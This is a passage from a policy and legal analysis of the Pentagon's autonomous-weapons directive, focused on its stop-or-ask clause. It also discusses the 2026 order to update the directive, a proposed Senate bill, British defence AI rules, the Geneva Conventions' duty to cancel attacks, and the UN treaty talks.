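The department's record on monitoring AI is mixed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office asked officials about ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey doesn't show that anyone broke the directive.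 The Pentagon's responsible AI division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026.

### Is a retry the same engagement?

The directive does not define "engagement". It could mean everything the weapon does against one target, or each separate shot. Suppose an operator activates the autonomous version of the launcher for the eight-step missile to attack military trucks in an area 5 km across until 12:10. The launcher selects a truck, but the first missile doesn't launch.

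| What happens next | What the 2023 text seems to require |
|---|---|
| The launcher fires a second missile at the same truck, in time and inside the area | Nothing more: the weapon is within its limits |
| The second missile could not arrive until 12:12 | Stop, or obtain operator input |
| The truck drives out of the area | Stop, or obtain operator input |
| The launcher loses the truck and finds a similar one inside the area | No input, unless the commander meant only the first truck |
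| The first missile may have launched without a report | No input, unless the commander set a limit on missiles |

In the first three rows, both meanings of "engagement" lead to the same answer. If the retry continues the old engagement, the old limits still apply. If it starts a new one, an autonomous weapon may proceed without further approval from the operator, but only within the limits the operator set when activating it.

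The semi-autonomous version differs in the fourth row because choosing another truck is a new target selection, which an operator must make in a semi-autonomous weapon. Just Security argues that hunting the scattered members of a tank formation could break the link to the original human judgment, even if the search stays inside the approved area. If the attack then violated the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

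As the last row shows, the clause's main weakness for retries is that it protects against an unwanted second missile only if someone has made the number of missiles one of the weapon's limits. The term "operational constraints" is broad enough to include a number of shots, a maximum age for the identification, or a required report from the tube, but the text does not list any of them. A commander who specifies only a time and an area may not realise how many retries he has authorised.

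### An update with no published text

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December, so it is unclear whether the stop-or-ask clause will survive, or whether the department has already changed it in an unreleased document.

The Pentagon has been building a command to use autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a memo of 30 November that schedules the command's initial operations for October 2027. She doesn't mention a revised directive.

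The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its stated reasons are that earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and came to depend on single suppliers, while competitors deployed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The update is meant to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command.

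The memorandum does not order the Pentagon to remove the clause, and parts of it support keeping it. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which the White House defines as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that stops or asks for input when it reaches a limit gives its operator a chance to do that. The clause also adds no delay while a weapon stays within its limits, so the senior reviews are a more obvious target for an effort to cut delays.

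The memorandum also says that no company may be able to disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An abort function is compatible with this rule if the military controls the function.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He said the existing directive ensures that weapons have geographical limits and allow for termination, both parts of the stop-or-ask clause. He also worried that an adversary might deliberately trigger an accident in an allied country so that the ally would restrict American bases or flights. He asked six questions, including how the new version would prevent friendly fire.

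Gallego's concern about haste is reasonable, since 90 days is little time to study how a change in wording would affect dozens of weapons. But keeping the directive unchanged would not prevent most of the friendly-fire cases described earlier. The Gettysburg shot at two American jets while the 2023 edition was in force, and its crew chose both targets.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition, said he was less concerned. He trusts the military to want reliable weapons, and he thinks Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force.

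The directive sets out how to approve autonomous weapons and does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 edition, noting that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. A defence official who told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" may have been describing military practice, which can change without a new directive.

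### Targeting doctrine

The Pentagon has also revised its doctrine for choosing targets. The military approved the new version in April 2026 but did not release it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document. A chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

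The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and an appendix on automation says that automation does not replace human thinking. The Joint Staff told Bloomberg News that the changes came from a multiyear process. Another official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

The chapter about the future does not authorise any weapon, and the directive's rules still apply to weapons that fit its description. But the stop-or-ask clause would become more important if operators monitored attacks instead of initiating them. If the operator is overloaded, a weapon that needs a person to start each attack waits, while one that is only monitored continues. The clause would then be one of the few rules that make the monitored weapon wait for an answer, and it would apply only once the weapon could no longer keep to its limits.

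### Putting the clause into law

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed drafted a bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, that would turn much of the directive into a statute. It would require operators to keep a way to deactivate weapons that show "unintended or illegal behavior", and it would forbid using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The bill's version of the directive's stop-or-ask clause is weaker than the original, perhaps by accident. The directive requires a weapon to be designed to stay within its limits, and also to stop or ask if it can't. The bill joins these two requirements with "or", so a reviewer would verify that the weapon is designed to complete its engagements within the limits or, "if not designed as described", that it will stop or ask. A weapon designed to stay within its limits would pass without any fallback, even though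 such a weapon can still partially fail. Replacing "or" with "and", and making the fallback apply whenever the weapon can't keep to its limits, would fix this.

The bill's exemption for defensive weapons is also broader. The Department of Defense directive exempts operator-supervised defences only from senior review, while the bill would exempt them from its whole policy on human oversight, including the duty to keep a way to deactivate them. For defence against sudden or massed attacks, the bill also omits the directive's condition that the weapon be defending a base or platform with people on it.

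Each approval would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant". Developers who retrain a model every month could therefore produce 36 versions under one approval if officials judged them all substantially similar. A weapon that never changed would still need another review after three years, which the directive does not require.

The bill requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's central phrase, and divides it into two levels according to the risk to human life if a weapon fails. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk, and level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk. Neither level specifies what a person has to do. According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human judgment depends on the situation.

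The bill's prospects improved in November 2026, when Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) names Reed as the Democrat in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. He and Coons would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, which begins in January 2027, and the president could veto it. According to NOTUS, a separate Senate defence bill would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of incidents involving autonomous weapons. Such reports would provide evidence on partial failures, which armed forces seldom publish voluntarily.

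### The British approach

The British Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), dated November 2024, covers AI in everything from office software to weapons. It puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The reliability principle requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Senior officers are responsible for ensuring that their organisations follow the principles.

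The British and American rules therefore cover different systems. A trained model that only ranks targets for a headquarters is AI, so the British rules apply to it, but the American Directive 3000.09 does not, because the model is not a weapon system. The directive clearly covers an old radar-directed gun with written target criteria, but it is less clear whether the gun counts as AI in Britain.

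The American clause is useful for partial failures because it describes a behaviour that testers can check. They can delay a launch past its time limit and see whether the weapon stops. The British principle of reliability is harder to reduce to one test, but it covers the classifier's errors as well as missed limits. If the missile hits a tractor on time and in the right area, it has failed on reliability even though it would satisfy the American stop-or-ask clause.

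### The duty to cancel an attack

The main treaty rule on stopping an attack is Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

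The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, considers the duty to cancel or suspend an attack part of customary law, which binds every state. The ICRC's version of the rule requires each side to do "everything feasible" to stop the attack.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I does not prohibit weapons that nobody can recall. Armies lawfully use artillery shells, which can't be recalled after firing. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack falls only on people with the authority and "practical possibility" to do so. On that reading, nobody breaks the rule by failing to stop a missile that has no abort link.

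The missing link still matters legally, because commanders must also take feasible precautions when choosing a weapon. The longer the time between launch and impact, the more can change. Suppose civilian vehicles pass close to a target at random, once every five hours on average. The chance that one arrives is about 1 in 300 during a shell's one-minute flight, 1 in 30 during a ten-minute missile flight, and 1 in 3 during a drone's two-hour patrol. A commander can reasonably accept a shell that can't be stopped, but would need a much better reason to send the drone without a link, an onboard check or a strict time limit.

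It is also unclear to whom a mistake must "become apparent". The Pentagon's law of war manual states that the rules on attacks impose duties on people, not on weapons. If a missile's classifier changes a target's label from "tank" to "bus" and no person sees the change, arguably nothing has become apparent to anyone who could act. A military could exploit that reading by buying weapons that report nothing, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. A better approach is to decide before launch what the missile does if the label changes, and to treat that decision as one of the feasible precautions.

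A failed launch gives the people in charge another chance to comply with Article 57, because the missile is still in its tube and they can suspend the attack by not restarting it. If they have time to identify the target again, the article probably requires them to do so before a retry. Software that retries automatically takes away that chance unless it makes an equivalent check itself.

The duty to stop an attack applies only once a mistake becomes apparent, which limits it as a safeguard. As far as is known, the operator in Tehran still believed that flight 752 was hostile when he fired the second missile, so the duty would not have stopped him.

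### Negotiations in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the rules on self-destructing mines. They asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The group adopted its elements in September 2026. In November, the convention's Review Conference provided for two more years of work and left the legal form open. The elements do not yet bind anyone, and they could still become a treaty or a political declaration.

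In the group's earlier report, from 2023, governments agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage, and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A fixed runtime monitor can enforce the limits on time and area, but not the one on types of target.

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately understand, predict and explain, and would ban using any autonomous weapon against people. For all other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit targets, duration, area and scale, and require human supervision that allows "timely intervention and deactivation". The ban on unpredictable weapons is the most relevant to learned targeting. It could prohibit many weapons that rely on image classifiers, depending on how strictly negotiators defined it.

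Well over a hundred countries support a treaty, and many favour the same combination of bans and limits. Austria, Brazil and Mexico are among the most active supporters. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", as Bloomberg News reported. According to Just Security, the UN aimed for a binding agreement by 2026. Countries will miss that target because of the Review Conference's timetable.

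The United States opposes a new treaty, arguing that existing laws of war apply and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. In 2018, it told the expert group that self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation mechanisms could reduce the danger to civilians. It prefers voluntary commitments such as its 2023 political declaration on military AI, which calls for safeguards against failure, including the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

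Russia also considers existing law sufficient and rejects a binding instrument. It objects to "meaningful human control" as a legal standard because it finds the term too vague. Even so, Russian papers to the group have listed ways of keeping control of a weapon: reliability, limits on targets, time and area, and human intervention to deactivate it.

Governments on both sides of the treaty debate accept many of the same technical safeguards. They disagree about whether the law should require states to use them and whether some weapons should be banned. In November 2025, 156 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution that called on the expert group in Geneva to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to future negotiations. The United States and Russia were among the five countries that voted against it. Because the Geneva talks work by consensus,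 either of them can block a treaty there. Supporters could negotiate one elsewhere, as happened with cluster munitions, but it would bind only the countries that joined.
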